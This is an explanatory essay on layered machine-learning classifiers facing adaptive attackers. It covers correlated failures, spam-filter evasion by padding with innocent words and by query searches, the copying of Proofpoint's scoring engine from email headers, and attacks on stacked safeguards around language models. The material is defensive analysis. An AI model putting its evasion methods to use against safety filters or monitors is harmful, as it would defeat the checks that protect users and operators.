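# Defence in depth for machine-learning classifiers facing adaptive attackers

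## What layering is supposed to do to an attacker

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In security work the categories are usually harmful and harmless, and the inputs are emails, program files, uploaded images or requests to a chatbot. The operator of the service uses the classifier to block harmful inputs and let the rest through. Unlike in most uses of machine learning, somebody gains when the classifier is wrong. A spammer whose message lands in the junk folder can reword it and send it again. An *adaptive attacker* is someone who knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) dates the game-theoretic study of this contest to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues analysed a spam detector facing a strategic sender.

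Operators often stack several detectors, each of which can flag an input or pass it on. Each detector is a *layer*, and most layers are one of three kinds. A *heuristic* is a hand-written rule, such as a blocked phrase or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a known malicious file. It takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it catches little that its author did not foresee. A *shallow model* is a learned classifier with little internal structure, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the input, a small set of decision trees, or a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum over the internal activity of a larger network. A *deep model* is a neural network that passes the raw content through many stages of computation and learns its own features. It can catch rewordings that are not in any rule, but it needs more compute per input, and its developers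 usually cannot predict exactly what it will flag.

An operator with several detectors has to combine their outputs into one verdict. Under an *any-layer rule*, the system blocks an input if at least one layer flags it. A *weighted sum* adds the layers' weighted scores and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold. A *stacked ensemble* uses another model, trained to turn the classifiers' outputs into one verdict. In a *cascade*, layers that need little compute screen every input and send only the doubtful ones to layers that need more. The choice of rule affects both what the defence catches and what an attacker can learn.

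The *miss rate* of a layer, or of a whole defence, is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

An attacker looking for gaps in a defence needs something to test inputs on. An *oracle* is anything that returns a result for those inputs and so reveals which ones the defence blocks, such as a free account with an email provider or a copy of an antivirus product on the attacker's own machine. Some oracles return only "blocked" or "passed", while others return a numerical score or the name of the rule that fired. An attacker without access to the real system may practise on a substitute and rely on *transfer*, which occurs when an input built to fool one classifier also fools another.

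### From trenches to filters

Stacking defences is usually called "defence in depth", a military term. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the strategy to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep networks of trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front line. Engineers at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state borrowed the imagery for reactor safety and seem to have used the phrase by 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. Computer security adopted the term around the turn of the century. The US Department of Defense (2000) ordered a defence-in-depth strategy for its information systems in a memorandum of 16 June, and the National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, a guide from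 about the same period, added that each mechanism must present "unique obstacles" to the adversary.

That condition is easy to overlook because many familiar examples of layering involve no adversary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI and illustrates the idea with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection alone. No opponent studies those measures beforehand and picks the route that all of them leave open. The report also cautions that such methods focus on accidents and malfunctions and are unlikely to be enough on their own.

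### The arithmetic of misses and false alarms

Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful inputs. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that another misses the same input, the miss rates multiply (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) and 0.1% of harmful inputs get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this multiplication as the claim behind layering, provided that the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates a failure probability of one in ten billion by assuming independence. Its main question is whether AI safety techniques share their failures.

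Layers may tend to miss the same inputs, which is called *correlated failure*. Suppose the first of three layers misses 10% of harmful inputs, the second misses 60% of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what both missed. The share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048, or 4.8%. That is 48 times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were independent, and nearly half of what one layer would let through alone. Each layer may still miss exactly 10% of harmful inputs when its developers test it by itself, so separate tests would not distinguish this stack from an independent one.

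For two layers there is an exact expression. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate of two layers that receive the same input as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two layers at 10% this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. The example above, where the second layer misses 60% of what the first missed, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but does not cancel it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through.

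When any layer can flag an input on its own, adding layers also adds false positives. Three layers that each have a false positive rate of 0.5% together flag about 1.5% of harmless inputs (1 − 0.995³) if their false alarms are independent. The combined rate is lower if the layers tend to flag the same harmless inputs.

Extra catches should be weighed against extra false alarms, because harmful inputs are normally rare. Take a service that handles a million inputs, 1,000 of them harmful. One layer catches 900 and flags about 5,000 harmless inputs. Adding the two correlated layers raises the catch to 952 and the false alarms to about 14,900. That is 52 more catches and about 9,900 more false alarms, whereas independent layers would have caught 99 more with the same number of false alarms. Samsinger and colleagues make a similar point about hardening a single model. Using published accuracy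 figures for an image classifier, they calculated that the hardened version gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 17% of its inputs are attacks.

### What an attack costs

Miss rates describe a particular set of inputs. An adaptive attacker does not draw inputs from a fixed set, so a more useful measure is how hard it is to produce one input that gets through. This difficulty has four parts.

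Preparation comes before any attack. Samsinger and colleagues include in it gathering intelligence about the target, stealing or imitating its model, and the data, hardware and labour needed to do so. An attacker prepares once and can use that preparation for many attacks.

Each test also adds to the attacker's expenses, because computation costs money and some services charge per query. These sums are small individually, but the number of tests can be very large. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) observes that attacks designed for stealth may send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, so the unflagged queries, though cheap, make up most of the total cost.

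Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a flagged query harms an attacker more than an unflagged one, because it may lead to throttling or a suspended account. They found that existing attacks drew many flags. Their redesigned attacks drew between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, though some needed far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counters that a few hundred flagged queries are still plenty to alert a defender. A failed attempt can also teach the defender something about the attacker's methods, which Samsinger and colleagues treat as a negative reward.

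Finally, changing an attack to get past a layer may make it less useful to the attacker. A fraudulent email that no longer asks for money will pass most filters and earn nothing. If each layer forces another such change, the input that gets through may do little harm, which is nearly as good for the defender as blocking it.

Any input that passes every layer also passes the hardest one, so beating the whole stack takes at least as much effort as beating the hardest layer. It takes no more than that if one change beats them all, but far more if the changes conflict, so that getting past one layer makes the input easier for another to catch. For example, an email that replaces suspicious words with odd spellings may pass a list of blocked phrases, but the spellings may make it stand out to a model trained on ordinary prose.

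*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) shows that the same number of servers providing the same service can protect it to very different degrees. If an attacker has to guess a different well-chosen password for each of N servers, the effort is multiplied by N. If the attacker finds one defect that opens a back door in all of them, the additional servers add almost nothing. If corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole set, each added server gives the attacker another way in. Experiments are needed to find where a set of classifiers falls in this range, and measuring how well attacks transfer between detectors provides some of the most direct evidence.

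### Searching for an input that passes

The number of tests an attacker needs depends heavily on what the oracle reveals. Suppose three successive layers each pass 1 in 100 of the attacker's candidate inputs. An attacker who sees only the final verdict has to find a candidate that passes all three. The chance per candidate is 1 in 100 × 100 × 100, so the search takes about 1,000,000 tries on average.

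Suppose instead that the attacker learns which layer refused and can keep each partial success. The attacker then needs about 100 tries to get past the first layer, about 100 more to get past the second while still passing the first, and another 100 for the third. The total is about 300 tries, which makes the search more than 3,000 times shorter with the same layers.

The figure of a million tries assumes that candidates pass each layer independently. If passing the first layer makes passing the others likely, as with the 60% and 80% pass rates in the earlier example, about 1 candidate in 208 passes all three, and an attacker who sees only the final verdict needs only about 200 tries. The figure of 300 assumes that the attacker can satisfy one layer without undoing the changes that satisfied another. If the changes conflict, the attacker loses earlier progress, and knowing which layer rejected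 a candidate helps much less.

The risk of being noticed makes a long search even harder relative to a short one. If an operator suspends an account after 100 flagged tries, an attacker needs about 10,000 accounts to make a million tries, but only three to make 300.

### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

Both calculations assume independence, which software engineers had already learned to distrust. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the technique to 1978. Its expected reliability came from the same multiplication as above, on the assumption that separate teams would make mistakes independently.

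*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that premise. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They had also revised the specification after an earlier trial so that ambiguous wording would not lead everyone to make the same error. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it was accepted, with a different set for each program, because a common test would have filtered out common faults. The experimenters then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version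 that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth of what they found. They rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level, with a statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

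Some of the pairs in their data look much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and an Irvine program failed on 936. Multiplying their failure rates predicts fewer than one shared failure. In fact, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup.

The mistakes behind such coincidences were subtle and had little to do with where the programmers had studied. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Three such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They also consider that ordinary testing may remove the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the common ones. Either explanation would also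 apply to classifiers, whose developers often test against the same public collections of known attacks.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment used only one problem and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Supporters of the method still objected, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA, goes further and argues that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

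Language models have revived the old question because they make additional versions of a program, or additional reviewers, very cheap. *Shape of Code* notes that people have started to experiment with many versions of one specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when models from one family write, defend and test the software, their errors will tend to coincide, and that defence in depth depends on independence.

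### Where the dependence comes from

Littlewood and Strigini applied these lessons to security. They begin by distinguishing three uses of the word "independent". Early writers on the subject hoped that independent teams would build independent versions, which would then fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal definition, and independent teams and versions do not guarantee it. Two vendors with separate staff and code can still sell filters that miss the same attacks.

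Their main example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack, under what amounts to an any-layer rule. For a particular attack x, let θ_A(x) be the probability that system A misses it and θ_B(x) the probability that system B does. Let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these probabilities over all the attacks that arrive. If the two systems miss any one given attack independently, then for the next, unknown attack

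P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. Two systems that work entirely separately can therefore still fail on the same attacks, because they face the same mix of easy and hard cases. In some of the software experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, the covariance was far larger than the product.

Suppose two types of attack are equally common, and two detectors each miss 2% of the first type and 18% of the second. Each detector misses 10% on average, and together they miss 1.64%, not the 1% you would get by multiplying their averages. If the second detector instead misses 18% of the first type and 2% of the second, its average is still 10%, but the pair misses only 0.36%. An adaptive attacker can widen this gap by sending only the second type, which raises the miss rate to 3.24% for the pair with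 the same weaknesses but leaves it at 0.36% for the pair with opposite ones. Because an average depends on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control, Littlewood and Strigini ask evaluators to measure detectors by category of attack.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to seek this kind of difference. Designers can keep the components apart and hope they turn out different (separation), require developers to use different methods (forced diversity), or identify where each component is weak and choose a partner that is strong there (tailored diversity). Only the last two aim for negative covariance, which would make the components fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini regard tailoring as what defence in depth properly requires, although most of the security proposals they reviewed did not attempt it. Because a pair's performance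 depends on how its weaknesses overlap, the two detectors that perform best individually may not make the best pair. Designers can't simply use every detector either, since each one adds cost and false alarms.

Recent measurements on language-model systems fit this account. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters on 1,119 actions that AI agents proposed to take, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that the pair would miss 1.4%, and it missed 1.3%. By the same calculation, two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together. They missed 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide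 to what it added to the stack. An added pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had let through.

The good result for the mixed pair is based on only seven joint misses, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The rule layer missed 52.9% on a separate collection from a domain that the rules did not cover. The study also did not include an adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

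Alotaibi and Ahmed did include such attackers, which makes the joint miss rate harder to calculate. That rate concerns a single input that beats every layer, whereas an attacker testing the layers separately can prepare a different input for each. In a stack that runs in sequence, an early layer may also alter what a later one receives. They therefore attacked seven safeguards around a language model singly and then in combination. Wherever the comparison had enough resolution, more attacks got through the combined stack than the separate measurements predicted. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The strongest safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but it let 19% through against a different attack that had a thirtieth of the search budget.

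## Email filters whose scores attackers could read

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that mail servers run on incoming messages. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) describes a version with several hundred tests, each looking for one characteristic of an email. Most are hand-written rules, such as one that fires when the subject line is all capitals. Some are network checks, which look up the sending server or a linked website in online lists of known spam sources. Nine belong to a shallow Bayesian model that learns from sorted mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. SpamAssassin adds up the points assigned to the tests that fire and labels the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold, which is 5 by default.

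The word model produces a number between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). SpamAssassin divides this range into nine intervals and treats each as a separate test. The high intervals add points and the lowest ones subtract them.

A filter might score an advertisement for cheap watches as follows, with points invented for illustration. Capitals in the subject line add 0.7 and the phrase "money-back guarantee" adds 0.8. The sending server is on one list of spam sources, which adds 1.0, and the linked shop is on another, which adds 2.0. The word model gives the text a spam probability of 0.97, and probabilities in that range add 3.0. The total is 7.5, which is high enough to send the message to the junk folder.

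The spammer now adds a few paragraphs of ordinary prose under the advertisement. The word model's output drops to 0.5, which adds no points in this example, and the total falls to 4.5. The message reaches the inbox even though the other four tests, including both network checks, still fire. An attacker can beat a weighted sum by removing enough points anywhere, without beating every layer. In this example, the attacker has to remove a little over 2.5 points.

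The weighted sum also limits the damage when an attacker beats one layer. Padding an email with innocent text can remove only the points that the word model controls, so if the other tests in the example had added up to 9, no amount of padding would have brought the total below 5.

A lot therefore depends on the weights. For version 3.2, which Biggio and his co-authors used, the SpamAssassin developers first trained a perceptron, a simple algorithm that adjusts the weights until they separate spam from legitimate mail in a large sample. They then changed the weights by hand because they did not trust the learned ones to hold up against spammers. Training tends to put most of the weight on the tests that worked best on the sample, which shows an attacker which tests to evade first. Administrators can change the weights again for their own servers.

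SpamAssassin normally records its result in the message's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs hide. The status header gives the message's total score, the threshold and the names of the tests it triggered, and a longer report can list the points for each test. Administrators use this information to find out why a message was misclassified. A spammer with a mailbox on the same server can also read it, and learn how far a message is from passing and which tests to evade.

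Often the spammer doesn't need the mailbox, because anyone can download SpamAssassin with its rules and default weights and run it privately, just as malware authors can with antivirus software. Most of the online lists it consults also answer queries from the public. A private copy returns full scores, and no operator sees the failed attempts. But the copy lacks the administrator's own changes and the word model that the target server has trained on its own mail. It therefore matters to the whole filter whether an attacker can beat a word model without a copy of it.

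### Adding innocent words

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied this question in 2005 with two shallow models. One was naive Bayes, the type of word model in SpamAssassin. It scores a message by a sum:

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a positive amount if it occurs more often in spam, or a negative amount if it occurs more often in legitimate mail. Because the model treats words as independent, a negative word lowers the score even when it is unrelated to the rest of the message. The other model, maximum entropy, is a form of logistic regression. Its training chooses weights to tell the two classes apart rather than to describe each class.

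Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They set a high false positive rate, 10%, partly because some of the labels were wrong. At that setting, the maximum entropy model missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights totalled −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

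Some of the simulated attackers had no access to the filter and had to guess which words would help. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, because spammers had been padding messages with them for some time. Common English words helped a little, but getting half of the blocked spam through would have taken between 845 and 2,110 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek's work as evidence that adding random or common words does not defeat a naive Bayes filter. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, about 112 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 past maximum entropy.

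Of the four word lists, the one typical of Reuters news articles was the most efficient against naive Bayes, but an attacker needed about 735 of its words against maximum entropy. The list typical of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, was the best against maximum entropy and the worst against naive Bayes, where an attacker needed 257 words.

Lowd and Meek did not run the two filters together, but their results give a rough idea of what stacking them would achieve. If either filter could block a message, a spammer would need a word list that works against both. The most efficient single list in their results comes from spoken English and takes about 256 words, compared with 149 for the harder filter alone. By this estimate, adding the second filter would make the padding about 70% longer. A spammer could mix lists to save words, but might also need more words, because the half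 of the spam that passes one filter may not be the half that passes the other.

Other simulated attackers could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. If a message is so close to the threshold that one word can change the result, an attacker can add a word and learn whether it helps or hurts the message's chances of getting through. Lowd and Meek compared a quick search, which stopped once it had found enough helpful words, with a longer one that looked for the most helpful words.

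| What the attacker could see | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Verdicts, quick search | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Verdicts, longer search | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but easier to beat once the attacker could query it. It gave some words very large weights, so an attacker needed little more than a few of those words to get a message through. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

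Whether 60,000 queries are too many depends on what the spammer gains from them. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

They also considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the web for real paragraphs that contain the words they need. The filter could give wrong answers at random, but the attacker can repeat each test and average out the errors, while ordinary users have their mail misclassified. Adding errors only near the threshold might be worse, because the attacker could tell from inconsistent answers that a message was close to it.

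Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. In a preliminary experiment, when spammers used the word lists from the quick search, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After examples of the padded messages were added to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and sometimes slightly more. But the attacker did not get to query the retrained filters, so the experiment shows that old word lists stop working without testing how hard it is to find new ones. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that the remedy depends on the operator retraining faster than spammers can search.

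Retraining gives attackers another way to harm the filter, because they write some of the mail it learns from. Nelson found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a statistical spam filter unusable. A better-informed attacker could remove a chosen legitimate email from the victim's inbox 90% of the time. Nelson notes that SpamAssassin uses its learned model as only one part of a broader strategy. The limit on the word model's points also helps, because a corrupted model cannot add more points than its top interval carries.

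### The number of queries an attacker needs

The word-list experiments show that a search can find a message that passes the filter, but they don't show how close that message is to the best one for the attacker. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) poses this as a mathematical problem. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit any others to see the verdict. The attacker also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, and each change makes it less useful. The goal is to find the most useful message that passes. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can find that message, or one nearly as useful, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features (for example, as its square or cube) rather than doubling with each new feature.

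A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. An attacker can learn to evade one from its pass-or-block verdicts, without seeing the weights or the score.

How close the attacker can get to the lowest-penalty evasion depends on the type of feature. If the features can take any value and each carries a fixed penalty per unit of change, the lowest-penalty evasion changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of penalty. The attacker can get within any chosen margin of the minimum penalty, such as 1%, though a smaller margin takes more queries.

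Most features in a spam filter, such as words, are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that, for features like these, an attacker can always find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally. Their method starts from a message that passes and repeatedly simplifies it, either by undoing an unnecessary change or by replacing two changes with one. Suppose it stopped with more than twice as many changes as necessary. The smallest set of changes that works would achieve the same result with less than half as many, so at least one of them would have to lower the spam score more than the attacker's two weakest changes combined. Replacing those two with that one would still leave a message that passes, so the method could not have stopped there.

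The attacker can do this without working out the whole filter. Lowd and Meek also proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a particular present-or-absent feature ever affects the verdict, so no known efficient method works in every case. That difficulty does little to protect the filter, because a spammer only needs to find one message that passes with few changes.

Some classifiers are harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two inputs and blocks everything else. An attacker who has one of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of combinations. The opposite extreme is a filter that blocks any message containing a feature on a forbidden list. This is the simplest any-layer rule, with one heuristic per layer, and an attacker can learn the whole list with about one query per feature.

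Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, later extended the theory to classifiers for which either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Several linear filters under an any-layer rule fit this description, because each filter passes everything on one side of a flat boundary and the overlap of such regions is always convex. If the features can vary continuously, adding linear layers doesn't make the number of queries an attacker needs exponential, even when the attacker sees only the final verdict.

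An attack can take many queries even when the number is polynomial. Lowd and Meek tested an improved version of their method on the two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and vocabulary. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, the median run against naive Bayes took 261,000 queries and ended with 23 changed words. Against maximum entropy, it took 119,000 queries and ended with 10 changed words. The worst run took almost 6.5 million queries.

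Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the median to 25,000 queries for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but the attacks had to change somewhat more words, 34 and 12 respectively. In all these settings, the typical evasion changed at most 17% more words than the minimum possible with the vocabulary, and none changed over 50% more. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy) because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that an attacker could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

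All of these counts are for an attacker who sees only verdicts. If a filter prints its exact score, the search is much shorter, because the attacker can find a word's weight by comparing the scores with and without that word, and does not need to find the threshold first.

### Splitting the tests among several classifiers

Lowd and Meek attacked one classifier at a time. Biggio and his co-authors, at the University of Cagliari, tested whether a filter with several classifiers would force a spammer to change more features. They used SpamAssassin's tests as the features and a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007, about two-thirds of them spam.

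The main experiment compared versions of the system that differed only in how they used the same tests. One version was a single linear classifier with all 549 tests that fired on at least one email in the collection. The other versions had 3 or 11 classifiers each. In each of these, one classifier was SpamAssassin's word model and the others were linear classifiers, with the remaining tests split among them at random. An any-layer rule combined the classifiers' verdicts.

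The watch advertisement shows why this might help. Suppose the two network checks, worth 3.0 together, form a separate classifier with a threshold of 2.5. The added prose still defeats the word model, but the network classifier blocks the message, so the spammer also needs a new server or web address. The drawback is that the network classifier would also block a legitimate newsletter that sets off only those two checks. Under the original sum, that newsletter would pass with 3 points out of 5.

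The simulated spammer knew every weight and threshold and could switch off any test with equal effort. The experimenters ran the comparison five times with different training samples. When the spammer could switch off at most one test, the single classifier missed about 70% of the spam, while the two sets of classifiers missed between 35% and 45%. On average, the spammer had to switch off up to twice as many tests to get past the sets as to get past the single classifier.

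Without an attack, the single classifier had fewer misses and fewer false positives than the split systems. Biggio and colleagues call its advantage slight, but it was two to three times better on their combined error measure, which counts a false positive as 100 times as bad as a miss. An operator who faces few targeted attacks might reasonably prefer the single classifier.

The experiment also assumes that every test takes the same effort to switch off. Renting a clean server may defeat several network checks at once, whereas removing the link to the shop would make the email useless to the spammer. The random split did not account for these differences either. If one change defeats tests in several classifiers, the any-layer rule gains less than the experiment suggests. Grouping tests that share a weakness in the same classifier could gain more, because that change would not affect the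 other classifiers.

Their other experiment was closer to how spam filters develop in practice, where developers add tests in response to new tricks. Biggio and colleagues divided 619 SpamAssassin tests into six batches and added them one batch at a time, without changing the existing weights or the threshold. After each addition, the simulated spammer worked out the best response. The filter generally did better as the number of tests grew, although without an attack it did not improve between 419 and 519 tests. The spammer also gained less and less by adapting. Against the larger sets, a spammer who kept using the best response to the previous set did worse than one who had changed nothing, because the filter now caught most of the modified emails and the effort of modifying them was wasted.

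This result depends heavily on how the experiment defined effort. It measured the spammer's effort as the number of points removed, so the least effort needed to get past the filter was always the message's total minus the threshold. If new tests add points to a spam message, evading the filter takes more effort by definition. The real effort may be quite different, as when a few paragraphs of pasted text remove 3 points from the watch advertisement. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a simplification. The main experiment is better evidence for using several classifiers, since it counts how many tests the spammer has to defeat and gives both designs almost the same information.

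### Copying Proofpoint's scoring engine

SpamAssassin's code is public, so a spammer can download most of the filter. A commercial filter's model is secret, but its scores may be enough to build a copy. With enough emails and their scores as training examples, an attacker can train a new model to predict the scores and then test messages on it privately. Scores are much better for this than verdicts, because they show how strongly the filter reacted even to messages far from the threshold. The attacker could then run the tens of thousands of queries in Lowd and Meek's longer searches on their own computer, and the operator would see only the emails used to collect the scores.

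Attackers could read the scores that Proofpoint, a company whose products filter email for other organisations, gave to emails. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for attacking the scoring system, from a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, published on 30 March 2020, later recorded the vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. According to the entry, an attacker could collect scores from email headers, train a "copy-cat" model on them and use what they learned from it to write emails that received better scores.

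Accounts differ on how far the attack got. The catalogue entry describes better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails" and gives no number of emails delivered. AVID (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the researchers bypassed the live system with emails that went undetected. A better score from one engine does not necessarily get an email past the whole product, a point central to Proofpoint's defence.

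Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies the copied engine as MLX, which detects spam. It makes four main points in reply:

- The copied number was an interim score within MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The "vast majority" of customers also ran a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint concludes that the method used to copy MLX would not work on it.
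- Customers could stop the scores from leaking. The researchers' method relied on bounce messages, the automatic replies that a mail system sends when an address doesn't exist, and these contained the score headers. Checking addresses before passing mail on would prevent such replies, and customers could also remove the headers altogether.

The company also says that MLX was not used to block viruses or malware and that its separate product for targeted attacks was unaffected. It acknowledges that the issue affected all versions of Email Protection, but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

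The second engine is Proofpoint's strongest argument for layering. An email tuned to score well on MLX might still be caught by an engine that has learned from a particular recipient's mail, since the attacker may not know what that mail looks like. Virus Bulletin describes an earlier proposal based on the same idea, which gives little weight to words an attacker could easily guess are in someone's vocabulary. But attacks can still transfer to an engine that is hard to copy. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers used words from public sources to get half of the blocked spam past filters they had never queried. Those filters were the same for all users, so the result does not show that a personalised engine would fail too. It does show why Proofpoint's argument needs to be tested by running emails tuned on the copied model through the second engine, and the company reports no such test. The second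 engine also gave no protection to the minority of customers who ran MLX alone.

The separate malware checks are another layer of defence. They limit what an attacker who beats MLX can deliver, but they do little against a fraudulent email that contains only text.

The score was an interim one, and later steps in the product made the final decision, so a good interim score did not guarantee delivery. But if the interim score contributed to that decision, an attacker could still use it to learn which words helped. Proofpoint does not explain how much the later steps could change the result.

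The five-minute updates affect how long a copied model stays accurate, not the number of layers or what the headers revealed. This is the retraining remedy that Lowd and Meek recommended. How well it works depends on how much each update changes the model. A new rule against one spam campaign may leave the values of most ordinary words unchanged, so an old copy would remain useful. Proofpoint says how often it updates the system but not how much the updates change the scores.

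The advice on bounces and headers deals only with disclosure. Checking addresses stops attackers from getting scores through bounce messages, but someone with a mailbox at a customer's organisation could still read them in the headers of delivered mail, so removing the headers is the more complete fix. Proofpoint says the headers mainly help customers see the scores in other services and that removing them does not affect how well the product works, yet it listed their removal as optional. Without the headers, an attacker could still learn from whether test emails arrived, but only through the much longer kind of search that Lowd and Meek measured.

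All of this is Proofpoint's own account, written in response to a public vulnerability report. Proofpoint gives no figure for "vast majority", and it supports its claims about the second engine with a description of the design, not measured miss rates.

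## Microsoft Defender's models on the device and in the cloud

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the malware scanner that comes with Windows, runs some of its layers on the user's computer and others on Microsoft's servers, in what the company calls the cloud protection service. An attacker can install Windows and test files against the device layers in private, but has to contact Microsoft's servers to test them against the cloud layers. Proofpoint also relied on an engine that attackers could not easily copy, but it published little about how its layers fit together. Microsoft described Defender's layers in some detail between 2017 and 2019, when the product was called Windows Defender Antivirus.

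### The path of a suspicious file

In the design that Microsoft (2017) published, Defender checks files in a cascade, where each step takes longer and examines the file more closely than the one before. The device classifies most files itself and queries the cloud only in "relatively rare cases", when it needs more information about a suspicious file.

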